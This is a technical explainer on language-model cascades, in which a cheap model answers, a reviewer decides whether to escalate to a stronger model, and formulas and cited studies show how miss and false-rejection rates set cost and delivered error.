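# Model cascades in which a cheaper model's review decides what a stronger model redoes

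## What is a cascade with a model as reviewer?

A model cascade sends every query to a cheap language model and only some queries to a stronger, more expensive one. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. A company's best model may cost four times as much per token as its everyday model, or a hundred times as much as its smallest. A cascade is meant to avoid the higher price whenever the cheap model would do the job. Nobody knows beforehand which queries those are, so a reviewer has to check each of the cheap model's answers and decide whether it is good enough. In most cascades, the reviewer is also a model.

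Suppose a user asks what twelve pens cost if a shop sells them at three for £2. The first model, the worker, writes a short solution and an answer. The reviewer sees the problem and the solution, but no answer key, and either accepts or rejects the solution. If it accepts, the user receives the worker's answer. If it rejects, the fallback model, which is stronger and more expensive, solves the problem from scratch, and the user receives its answer instead.

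The worker's answer may be right (£8) or wrong (£24, say, if it charged £2 a pen), and the reviewer may accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. The saving comes from right answers that the reviewer accepts. Rejecting a right answer causes an unnecessary call to the fallback model, and the share of right answers rejected is the false-rejection rate, *f*. When the reviewer rejects a wrong answer, the fallback model makes a second attempt, whose value depends on how good that model is at the problem. When the reviewer accepts a wrong answer, the user receives it with no sign that it is wrong. The share of wrong answers accepted is the miss rate, *m*. The total cost and the number of errors that reach users both depend on these two rates and on *q*, the share of the worker's answers that are wrong.

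*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) uses the same three roles and calls them student, verifier and teacher. Its formal description adds an oracle that always correctly judges whether an answer is right, but only for the analysis. Rajput et al. point out that an operator who had such an oracle would use it as the reviewer.

Other papers call the two models weak and strong, or proxy and oracle, and "deferral" usually means what "escalation" means here. Database engineers often use "oracle" for the larger model, even though it can be wrong. Some cascades have three or more models, but most of the research concerns a single pair. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which even the last model may decline a query, which the system then discards.

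### Ways to review an answer

The review that takes the least compute uses probabilities the worker has already produced. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one, so each finished answer comes with a list of its tokens' probabilities. A program can reduce that list to one score. Wu and colleagues use a normalised token probability, keeping the answer if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise sending the query to the stronger model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tests five scores of this kind, none of which needs another model call, including the lowest probability of any token in the answer and the margin by which the model preferred one token over another.

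These scores measure the probability the worker assigned to its own words, so a wrong date can score as high as a right one. Wu and colleagues treat overconfidence as a known failing of language models that a threshold has to allow for. A confidence score can also come from asking the worker how sure it is, or from running it several times and counting how often the answers agree. Bouchard leaves both methods out of his comparison because they require extra generation, which reduces the saving.

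A trained scorer is a second, usually much smaller, statistical model that learns from examples already marked right or wrong. One of Bouchard's scorers predicts whether the worker was correct from the five token-probability scores, and another does so from an embedding of the prompt and response, which is a list of numbers that summarises a text. He also trains two scorers to predict how much better the next model would do than the current one. If both models would get a query wrong, a scorer that accurately predicts only the worker's correctness will send the query on, and the operator will pay twice for a wrong answer. Scoring by predicted improvement can avoid this, because a query with little predicted improvement can stay with the current model.

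A third option is to have a language model judge the answer. The judge reads the query and the worker's answer, including any reasoning, and says whether the answer is correct. Rajput and colleagues had OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini) judge mathematical solutions by Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They withheld the correct answers from the judges and used them to score the verdicts. The judges accepted some wrong reasoning that looked convincing and rejected some sound reasoning that looked unusual. But a judge can also assess a summary or a legal memo, where no answer key exists and token probabilities reflect wording as much as content.

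A second model can also produce its own answer without seeing the first, instead of judging the first, and a program can then compare the two. The comparison is easy when the answer is a number, a label or a multiple-choice letter. Deciding whether two essays mean the same thing will probably take another language model. If two numerical answers to the same arithmetic problem differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because two models can make the same mistake, and language models do so more often than they would if their errors were independent.

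Finally, a computer can check some work directly, by running a program's tests or substituting a solution back into its equation. This is the only case in which the verdict doesn't come from a fallible model. Rajput and colleagues include such a check as a control condition, where the miss rate is zero by construction. Outside mathematics the check is rarely so complete. Software tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and if a language model wrote them, the review again depends on a fallible model.

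### Routers and speculative decoding

Two other techniques also pair a small model with a large one, and both are easy to confuse with a cascade.

A router chooses one model for each query by looking at the query alone, before any answer exists. It typically uses a classifier trained on past queries or on people's preferences between answers. Snowflake, a cloud database company, offers a router called Cortex AI Gateway. In TechRadar's *The reality is that not every task requires the most advanced*, Snowflake's marketing manager described it as sending simple tasks to an efficient open model and requests that need deeper reasoning to a frontier model. A router's cost is one answer per query, whereas a cascade's cost includes the worker every time and the fallback model whenever the reviewer rejects. But because the reviewer sees the worker's answer, a cascade can catch a bad answer to a query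 that looked easy, which a router can't do.

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by a large model. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in parallel. This check is different in kind from a reviewer's. For each drafted token *x*, the system has the exact probability *s*(*x*) that the small model gave it and the exact probability *L*(*x*) that the large model gives it. The system keeps the token with probability min(1, *L*(*x*)/*s*(*x*)). Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does, in proportion to the difference *L* − *s*.

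Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only two continuations are possible. The small model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3, while the large model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The draft contains "Sydney" 70% of the time, and the system keeps it in one in seven of those cases, or 10% overall. The draft contains "Canberra" the other 30% of the time, and the system always keeps it. In the remaining 60% of cases, the system replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra". The output is therefore "Sydney" 10% of the time and "Canberra" 90% of the time, the same as if the large model had written it alone. In general, if the small model gives a token probability *s* and the large model gives it *L*, the token appears with probability min(*s*, *L*) from kept drafts plus max(0, *L* − *s*) from replacements, which always adds up to *L*.

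Speculative decoding therefore matches the large model's output distribution, including its errors ("Sydney" still has a 10% chance). It also runs the large model over every token, so the gain is in speed. A cascade saves money because it often skips the large model, but it can then no longer guarantee a match with that model's output. Rajput and colleagues attribute the difference to the information available to the check. Speculative decoding compares each token with a distribution the system has in full, whereas a cascade's reviewer has to infer whether a claim is true, and no calculation like the one above turns its verdicts into the answers the fallback model would have given.

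### Origins and a production system

The cascade for language models goes back to FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in 2023. Their method selects models from a pool and, together with that choice, sets the score each model's answer needs to be accepted. Bouchard credits them with the trained scorer that works from the prompt and the response, and notes that they experimented only with chains of three models. AutoMix, by Pranjal Aggarwal, Aman Madaan and colleagues, followed later in 2023 with self-verification, in which the cheap model checks its own answer. This needs no second model and no trained scorer, but because the same model writes and reviews the answer, it is likely to miss its own factual errors.

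*Cortex AISQL* (2025), Snowflake's paper on its commercial database engine, describes a cascade in a function called AI_FILTER, which filters the rows of a table by a condition in ordinary language, such as whether a customer review complains about delivery. Tables may have millions of rows. A small model, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads every row and estimates the probability that it meets the condition. The engine compares this estimate with two thresholds. It counts rows above the upper threshold as matches and rows below the lower one as non-matches, without consulting a larger model. It sends the rows in between to a larger model, such as Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, until the budget runs out. It then uses the small model's answers for the remaining rows.

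The reviewer here is the worker's own confidence. The engine sets the thresholds using a sample of rows that it also sends to the larger model, whose answers it uses as labels. If both models make the same mistake on a row, the procedure does not correct it. Public documentation of products that use a separate model as reviewer is harder to find, and what is known about that arrangement comes mainly from experiments.

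It is also unclear how widely Snowflake's cascade runs today. The 2025 paper says that the engine switches it on automatically when a customer runs an ordinary AI_FILTER query. But *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), a benchmark for database queries that call language models, describes each of Snowflake's AI functions as running on one fixed model at any given time, which seems inconsistent with a cascade that divides the rows between two models. Development has continued, and *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) presents two new ways to decide which rows to escalate, both designed for the same engine. One of them reached the same quality as an earlier method with up to 58% fewer calls to the larger model.

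### The price gap

A fallible reviewer can be worth using because it costs less than the stronger model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised a model close to the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of its token prices. The gap narrowed slightly when OpenAI released successors to both models on 17 November. The new Astra costs four times as much as the new Sol, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The price gap between Astra and the smallest model in the September list is much larger.

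| Model | List price from | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 |

The cost of a job depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as on its list price, as Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026) points out. Here, though, the gap in cost per task is about the same as the gap in list prices. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put the cost of a task in its general index at $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol, with scores of 62 and 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to existing software, Sol scored within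 half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI's own figures. For work like that, an operator may do better to use Sol for everything than to run a cascade. A cascade makes more sense where the stronger model is clearly better on some queries and the cheaper one is good enough on most of the rest.

The review also costs money. At the November prices, a job with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs 16 cents on Astra and 4 cents on Sol. Having a second copy of Sol review the answer and write a 200-token verdict adds 2.6 cents, because the reviewer has to read both the original input and the answer. An accepted job therefore costs 6.6 cents, less than half of Astra's price. A rejected job costs 22.6 cents because Astra has to redo it, which is more than the operator would have paid to send it straight to Astra.

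## How do the reviewer's mistakes set cost and delivered error?

An invented example shows how *q*, *m* and *f* set a cascade's cost and the number of errors that reach users. Suppose the worker answers 1,000 queries and gets 200 wrong, so *q* = 0.20. The reviewer accepts 30% of the wrong answers (*m* = 0.30) and rejects 10% of the right ones (*f* = 0.10). A worker answer costs 1 unit, a review 0.5 and a fallback answer 10. The fallback model is wrong on 30% of the queries the worker gets wrong and on 1% of those it gets right, because queries that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

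The reviewer catches 140 of the 200 wrong answers. It also rejects 80 of the 800 right ones, so the fallback model receives 220 queries, or 22%. In general:

escalation rate = *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

Only the escalated queries add the price of the fallback model:

cost per query = worker + reviewer + escalation rate × fallback

That comes to 1 + 0.5 + 0.22 × 10 = 3.7 units, against 10 for sending everything to the fallback model.

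Users receive the 60 wrong answers that the reviewer accepted. They also receive 42 wrong answers from the fallback model, which fails on 30% of the 140 mistakes the reviewer caught, and about one more from the 80 right answers it rejected. The total is about 103 errors, or 10.3%. The fallback model alone would have made 68 (6.8%), so this cascade saves 63% of the cost and delivers about half as many errors again. If *a* is the fallback model's error rate on queries the worker gets wrong, and *b* its error rate on those the worker gets right, then:

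delivered error rate = *qm* + *q*(1 − *m*)*a* + (1 − *q*)*fb*

The first term is the accepted-error rate, and the other two are the fallback model's errors. Rajput and colleagues also report these two parts separately.

Notation differs between papers. Rajput and colleagues write β for the miss rate. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses β for the share of right answers accepted, which is 1 − *f* here, and α for the share of wrong answers accepted. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (Ahuja, 2026) uses *q* for the worker's accuracy, which is 1 − *q* in this report's notation.

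### The fallback model gets the hard queries

In the example, the fallback model is wrong on 6.8% of all queries but on 19.5% of the ones it receives, because most of those are queries the worker has already failed. A calculation that uses the overall rate therefore underestimates the cascade's delivered error. Ahuja's formula has a single error rate for the fallback model, and setting it to 6.8% gives a delivered error rate of 7.5% instead of 10.3%. Ahuja acknowledges that the assumption is optimistic.

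*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) reports a test of a cascade on 1,319 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. GPT-6 Luna answered each question, a second call to Luna rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol redid the rejected answers. Sol was right on 97.88% of all the questions but on only 94.12% of those the cascade sent it. A prediction based on Sol's overall accuracy put the cascade's accuracy at 98.92%, but the actual figure was 97.95%, so the prediction missed nearly half of the cascade's errors.

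Those percentages imply that Sol, the fallback model, received about 340 questions and got about 20 wrong, while the reviewer accepted only about seven wrong answers. Most of the cascade's errors therefore came from Sol, and a better reviewer could have prevented few of them. Sol alone would have made about 28 errors, one more than the cascade. But this was a single run on one benchmark that is easy for both models.

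Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a formula that compares a reviewer with random escalation. If the operator in the example sent a random 22% of queries to the fallback model, the delivered error rate would be 0.78 × 20% + 0.22 × 6.8% = 17.1%. The formula then makes two corrections, each of which is a covariance, a measure of how much more often two events coincide than they would by chance:

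- Random escalation would pick up 22% of the worker's errors, or 4.4% of all queries. The reviewer sends on 14%, which lowers the delivered error rate by 9.6 points.
- The fallback model would be wrong on 1.5% of all queries if it received a random 22%. It is wrong on 4.3%, because it receives harder ones, and this adds 2.8 points.

The result is 10.3% again. Zellinger and Thomson expect the second correction to be much smaller than the first in practice, which makes the first a good guide to how well a cascade works. In the example, the second correction is smaller but still cancels more than a quarter of the reviewer's benefit.

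Even *a* and *b* are simplifications, because they assume that the fallback model does as well on the mistakes the reviewer catches as on those the reviewer misses. They also assume that the right answers a reviewer rejects are typical, when they may well belong to harder queries. An operator can avoid both assumptions by measuring the fallback model on the rejected queries.

### Missed errors make a cascade cheaper

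Suppose the operator switches to a reviewer that costs the same and still rejects 10% of the right answers, but misses only 10% of the worker's errors. The new reviewer catches 180 errors instead of 140, so the fallback model answers 40 more queries. This raises the cost from 3.7 to 4.1 units and lowers the delivered error rate from 10.3% to 7.5%.

Every error the reviewer misses saves the price of a call to the fallback model. A reviewer that accepted everything would cut the cost to 1.5 units and leave the error rate at the worker's 20%. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that a checker that accepts almost everything "produces excellent cost numbers". An operator who compares reviewers by cost alone will tend to choose one that misses more errors.

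The escalation rate is no better a guide. In the example, a perfect reviewer would escalate 20% of the queries, and so would a reviewer that rejected a random fifth of the answers. The two cascades would cost the same, but the one with the perfect reviewer would deliver errors on 6.0% of queries and the one with the random reviewer on 17.4%.

Rajput and colleagues describe the same tension in their tests on hard maths problems. GPT-4.1, one of their stronger reviewers, missed only about 5% of the worker's errors but escalated 46% of the queries, when only 39% of the answers were wrong. They conclude that it catches errors by rejecting too much. By the escalation formula, however, only about 9 of the 46 points are right answers it rejected, which implies a false-rejection rate of roughly 15%. The other 37 or so are errors it caught. Even a perfect reviewer would have escalated 39% of the queries,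 so most of the expense came from the worker's high error rate, and a reviewer could have avoided it only by letting errors through.

Compared with using the fallback model alone, the cascade in the original example saves 6,300 units per 1,000 queries and delivers about 35 more errors, so it saves about 180 units per extra error. If a wrong answer does more than about 180 units of damage, the operator should use the fallback model for every query.

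Zellinger and Thomson made this comparison in dollars, using the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark and cascades in which the worker judged its own answers. Leaving aside the time users spend waiting, they found that the larger model alone generally did better than a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. However, a cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as the worker did better than the larger model alone even when an error cost up to $10,000. They attribute this to Llama's skill at judging its own answers, but acknowledge that the results may be biased in its favor because it also graded the experiment, with access to the reference answers.

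### How a cascade can beat its fallback model

With a perfect reviewer (*m* = *f* = 0), the fallback model receives exactly the 200 queries the worker got wrong, and the cost is 3.5 units. The fallback model fails on 60 of them, so the delivered error rate is 6.0%, lower than the fallback model's 6.8% when used alone. The difference is eight queries that the fallback model would have got wrong, for which the cascade keeps the worker's correct answers.

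Both models get the remaining 60 queries wrong, so no reviewer can help with these. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, in general, a system that always returns one of its models' answers is wrong at least as often as all of its models are wrong on the same query. So 6.0% is the lowest error rate this pair of models can reach in a cascade, however much the operator spends on review.

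The benefit can be large when the two models fail on different queries. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of two models that are each right half the time, independently of each other. Choosing between them blindly gives 50% accuracy, and a cascade with a perfect reviewer gives 75%.

An imperfect reviewer has to set those gains against its misses. In the original example, it accepts 60 wrong answers, 42 of which the fallback model would have corrected. It also accepts 720 right answers, about seven of which the fallback model would have got wrong. The cascade therefore delivers 35 more errors than the fallback model alone. For the cascade to come out ahead, we need:

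*qm*(1 − *a*) < (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*b*

With the example's other numbers unchanged, the miss rate would have to be below about 5%.

The right-hand side is small when the fallback model rarely fails where the worker succeeds. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this problem for cascades that grade work against a rubric. On the test sets with graded scales, the best cascades that began with Jev, a cheap judge, kept at most 14 verdicts per set that Jev got right and the fallback judge got wrong.

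Elbakoury and colleagues found a clear gain from a cascade of three small Qwen2.5 models in which a program checked each answer against a source text. The program accepted only about a quarter of the first model's answers, but none of those were wrong. The cascade scored 76.95%, against 67.19% for the largest model alone, at about 1.12 times the cost, excluding the check. The scoring also penalised answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain may reflect formatting.

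A cascade can also be worthwhile without beating its strongest model, if the realistic alternative is a weaker one. Bouchard compared two-model cascades with choosing a single model from the same pool of eight, and found the cascades 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average, depending on the benchmark.

### The break-even point

A cascade costs less than the fallback model alone if:

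worker + reviewer < accepted share × fallback

The left side is what the operator spends on every query, and the right side is what the accepted answers save. In the running example, 1.5 is well below 0.78 × 10 = 7.8, and the cascade would break even if the reviewer accepted only 15% of answers.

A cascade can save less when the two models are closer in price. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) considers a stronger model that costs 2.7 times as much as the cheap one, with no separate charge for review. The cascade then has to accept more than 37% of the cheap model's answers to cost less than using the stronger model alone, and it saves 43% if it accepts 80%. For the job priced earlier, GPT-6.2 Sol costs 6.6 cents as both worker and reviewer, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs 16 cents as the fallback model, so the break-even share is 41%.

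Leaving out the reviewer's cost can greatly overstate a cascade's savings. In the GSM8K experiment, the cascade was 2.19 times cheaper than using Sol for everything, but it would have seemed 2.70 times cheaper without the cost of the review calls. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a hypothetical three-model cascade that is 9.8 times cheaper than the strongest model when a simple automatic check reviews the answers, but would be only 1.9 times cheaper if a mid-priced language model reviewed them.

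The saving is what the fallback model would have cost on the accepted queries. Harder queries often take more tokens, so if the accepted queries are the short ones, using the fallback model's average cost over all queries will overstate the saving. Meeting the break-even condition also doesn't show that the answers are good, since a reviewer that accepts everything meets it most easily.

### Moving the acceptance threshold

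Many reviewers give each answer a score, and the operator sets the threshold score above which the cascade accepts an answer. With a higher threshold, the cascade rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones, so *m* falls and *f* rises. The possible pairs of *f* and 1 − *m* form the reviewer's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The operator can choose any point on this curve by moving the threshold, but improving the curve itself requires a better reviewer.

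The next table uses the same worker and fallback model. Its low and high thresholds are additional made-up settings for the original reviewer.

| Arrangement | *m* | *f* | Escalation rate | Cost per query | Delivered error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 1.5 | 20.0% |
| Low threshold | 0.50 | 0.04 | 13.2% | 2.8 | 13.0% |
| Original threshold | 0.30 | 0.10 | 22.0% | 3.7 | 10.3% |
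| High threshold | 0.10 | 0.30 | 42.0% | 5.7 | 7.6% |
| Better reviewer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 26.0% | 4.1 | 7.5% |
| Perfect reviewer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.0% | 3.5 | 6.0% |
| Fallback model alone | – | – | – | 10.0 | 6.8% |

The high threshold and the better reviewer both lower the miss rate to 10%, and their delivered error rates are almost the same. But the high threshold costs more, 5.7 units per query compared with 4.1, because it sends 240 right answers to the fallback model, while the better reviewer sends 80.

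Raising the threshold avoids more errors, but at an increasing cost per error. Going from the low threshold to the original one costs about 32 units per error avoided, and going from the original to the high one costs about 76. If the reviewer rejects everything, the operator gets the fallback model's error rate at a cost of 11.5 units, because the operator still pays for the worker and the reviewer. The best threshold depends on how much an error costs and which errors the fallback model can fix.

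### Two error rates for accepted answers

The original reviewer accepts 780 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The accepted-error rate is 6% of all 1,000 queries, which is how much the reviewer's misses add to the delivered error rate. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong is 7.7%, because only the 780 accepted answers are counted.

The error rate among accepted answers and the accepted-error rate, which is measured over all queries, differ more when the reviewer accepts fewer answers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a stage that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is 20%, but the accepted-error rate is 2%. Sun and colleagues use the accepted-error rate because it can be added up across the stages of a longer cascade, where each query is accepted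 at most once.

However, a low accepted-error rate doesn't show that the reviewer is any good. If a worker is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer accepts one answer in ten at random, the expected result is the same as in that example. The accepted-error rate is 2% only because the cascade sends 90% of the queries to the fallback model, and neither measure counts that model's errors.

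## When is it worth passing work to the stronger model?

By the time a verdict comes in, the operator has already paid for the worker's answer and the review, so the only cost still open is the fallback call. The call is worth making if it raises the chance of a correct answer by enough:

chance that the fallback model is right − chance that the worker is right > *c*

Here *c* is the price of a fallback call divided by the damage a wrong answer does. In the running example, a fallback call costs 10 units. If a wrong answer does 100 units of damage, *c* is 0.10, and escalation is worth it only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

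*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule does better. An operator who can't put a price on errors can instead limit the escalation rate and set *c* to stay within that limit. The same rule then gives the fewest errors. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) gives a version for choosing one of several models before any has answered. The best choice is the model with the highest estimated quality minus a weight times its estimated cost.

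Escalation rescues a query when the worker was wrong and the fallback model is right, and does harm in the reverse case. Otherwise it doesn't change the result. The left side of the rule equals the chance of a rescue minus the chance of harm. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that this difference is the right score for ranking queries when the budget covers a fixed number of calls. If the operator has picked a query with a smaller expected gain than one left out, swapping the two can't lower the expected accuracy, and repeated swaps lead to the list with the largest gains.

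### Escalating when the worker is probably wrong

Most cascades use a simpler rule and escalate when the worker is probably wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies this rule to agents, which work through a task in many steps. The system keeps estimating whether the worker will eventually succeed, and uses that estimate to decide when to hand the task to a stronger model.

The simpler rule, which escalates a decision when the cheaper model's confidence falls below a threshold, can work well. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests it on 4,850 grading decisions, using Jev as the cheaper judge and GPT-6 as the fallback. The cascade escalated 23% of the decisions and agreed with the reference verdicts 90.2% of the time, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, at a third of GPT-6's fee. The threshold was based on how much loss of accuracy was acceptable, because nobody had put a price on a wrong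 verdict.

The running example shows why the two rules often agree. Let *p* be the worker's chance of being wrong on a particular query. If the fallback model fails on 30% of the worker's errors (*a*) and on 1% of its right answers (*b*), whatever the query, then:

expected gain = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b* = 0.71*p* − 0.01

The expected gain rises steadily with *p*, the worker's chance of error, so ranking queries by *p* also ranks them by expected gain. The operator only has to choose the threshold carefully. With *c* = 0.10, the operator should escalate whenever *p* is above about 15%, well below the 50% at which the worker becomes more likely wrong than right.

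The rules lead to different decisions when *a* and *b* vary from query to query. Suppose a cascade receives two queries. One is a multiple-choice question about a minor painter, on which both models are more or less guessing. The other is a long compound-interest problem, on which the worker often makes mistakes and the fallback model rarely does.

| Query | Worker right | Fallback model right | Gain from escalating |
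|---|---|---|---|
| Minor painter | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Compound interest | 60% | 95% | 35 points |

An operator who can make only one call to the stronger model, and chooses the question the worker is most likely to get wrong, will use it on the painter question. The expected number of correct answers is then 0.35 + 0.60 = 0.95. Using the call on the interest problem instead gives 0.30 + 0.95 = 1.25.

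Moving the confidence threshold doesn't help, because any setting that escalates the interest problem also escalates the painter question. The operator then spends 10 units on a five-point gain worth 5. If both models were certain to fail, the gain would be zero, no matter how sure the reviewer was that the worker had made a mistake.

### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the simpler rule works exactly when ranking queries by the worker's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by the worker's advantage over the fallback model. This holds, for instance, if the fallback model is equally likely to be right on every query, as a perfect model would be. Even where the orders differ, a wrong decision loses only the gap between the expected gain and *c*, so mistakes about borderline queries do little harm.

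They then built three situations in which the simpler rule fails, using image classifiers:

- **A specialist as the fallback model.** The first model had learned all the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second had seen every dog picture but only a small fraction of the rest. The confidence rule passed it pictures of other things, on which it was worse than the first model. When the second model had trained on everything, knowing its confidence as well added little.
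- **Unpredictable labels.** The researchers gave the training pictures in up to 25 of 100 categories random labels. Neither model could do better than chance on these categories, but the first model's low confidence sent the pictures on anyway.
- **A change in the mix of queries.** Both models trained on data in which some categories had 500 pictures and others only 50, and the test used all categories equally. The larger model coped better with the rare categories, and the first model's confidence did not show where this advantage lay.

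All three have plausible counterparts in language tasks: a fallback model tuned for code, questions with no settled answer, and customers who start asking about a new product. The experiments show how the rule fails, but they used small image classifiers, so they don't measure how often it fails for language models.

Applying the confidence rule to text raised a separate problem, because a classifier gives one probability for its label but a language model gives one for every token. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studied this with FLAN-T5, an early family of instruction-following models. Multiplying the token probabilities penalises long answers. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, while a hundred tokens at 0.99 each give 0.37, so the cascade escalates the long answer even though each of its tokens had a higher probability. Averaging the probabilities can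 overcorrect and escalate short answers.

Averaging also hides a single doubtful word. If a model gives a person's name a probability of 0.10 and the other 99 tokens 0.99 each, the geometric mean is still 0.97. Gupta and colleagues tried using the lowest token probability, or some other point in the distribution, but no single choice worked on every task. They got the most consistent results by training a small model on several such points. The five token-probability scores in Bouchard's study build on this line of work.

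### Balancing several thresholds

A cascade of three models has two thresholds, and Bouchard derives a condition for setting them together. At the best setting for a given budget, escalating a query that falls exactly on either threshold must yield the same expected gain in accuracy per unit of expected further cost. If escalation gained three points of accuracy per dollar at the first threshold and one point at the second, the operator could escalate slightly more at the first and slightly less at the second, and get more accuracy for the same money.

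The further cost includes any later calls for the same query. With two models, there is one threshold, and the condition reduces to the rule at the start of this section, applied to the average query at the threshold. The condition assumes that the best policy is to escalate some queries but not all.

Bouchard checked this with a search that shifted escalations towards the threshold with the better ratio. On the calibration data, the search came within 0.07 percentage points of an exhaustive search's accuracy. On separate test data, the two differed by at most 0.12 points.

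### What a good score has to tell apart

Bouchard also gives a formula for how much escalating by score can improve on escalating at random. It uses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

The worker's score has two AUROCs that matter here. One, *U*, measures how well the score predicts whether the worker is right. The other, *V*, measures how well the same score predicts whether the fallback model would be right. If *u* and *v* are the two models' accuracies, then:

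average gain over random escalation = *u*(1 − *u*)(*U* − ½) − *v*(1 − *v*)(*V* − ½)

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Rank the queries by score, and let *r* be a query's position, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. If the operator escalates the lowest-scoring share *t*, a query goes to the fallback model when *r* is below *t*. Under random escalation it goes with probability *t*.
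2. Averaged over all values of *t*, the difference between the two policies is ½ − *r*. A query near the bottom of the ranking gets up to half a call more than it would at random, and a query near the top up to half a call less.
3. Multiply this by the change in correctness that escalation brings, and average over the queries. The result is the covariance of *r* with the worker's correctness minus its covariance with the fallback model's correctness. Each covariance equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (AUROC − ½).

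In the running example, the worker is right on 80% of queries and the fallback model on 93.2%. Suppose the score predicts the worker's errors with an AUROC of 0.85. If it carries no information beyond whether the worker was right, its AUROC for the fallback model's errors is about 0.76, because the two models' errors overlap, and the average gain is 4.0 percentage points. If the score also reflects how hard a query is for both models, its AUROC for the fallback model's errors might be 0.90, and the average gain falls to 3.1 points even though the score predicts the worker's errors equally well.

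An operator who compares reviewers only by how well they spot the worker's errors will therefore miss part of what matters. But the formula averages over every escalation rate from 0 to 100%, so it can't predict how the cascade will perform at a particular threshold.

### Why a third model rarely helps

Bouchard's experiments used eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The five benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (competition problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming). For each of nine scores, he chose the best models and thresholds on half of the queries and tested them on the other half. He repeated this over 50 random splits and 500 budgets.

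The gains of 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best affordable single model all come from cascades of at most two models. Raising the limit to three, four or five models gave 135 further comparisons (nine scores on five benchmarks at each of the three limits). In 118 of them, allowing longer cascades did not improve average accuracy, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

Some of the longer cascades did much worse. With one trained score on SimpleQA, allowing five models lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. With more models and thresholds to choose from, the search can more easily overfit to chance patterns in the calibration data. But overfitting is only part of the explanation, because even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same queries, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks.

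To find out what was missing, he replaced the real scores with simulated ones. At first, each simulated score depended only on whether its own model was right. The simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores in the two-model cascades. Adding a third model now improved accuracy by 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks, but there was still no gain on LiveCodeBench.

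He then mixed query difficulty, measured as the share of the other seven models that got the query wrong, into the scores and adjusted them to keep each score's AUROC for its own model at 0.9. At the strongest mix, the third model's gain on those four benchmarks turned into a loss of 0.04 to 0.15 points. On MATH, the AUROC of the first model's score for predicting whether the later answer was correct rose from 0.67 to 0.93. Its average gain over random escalation fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, even though its AUROC for the first model's own errors was still 0.9.

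The two-model cascades lost some of their advantage too, but they still beat the best single model on every benchmark. Bouchard built the simulated scores from the correct answers, and other ways of building them might give different figures, but the direction of the effect matches what his formula predicts.

### Training a score on the gain

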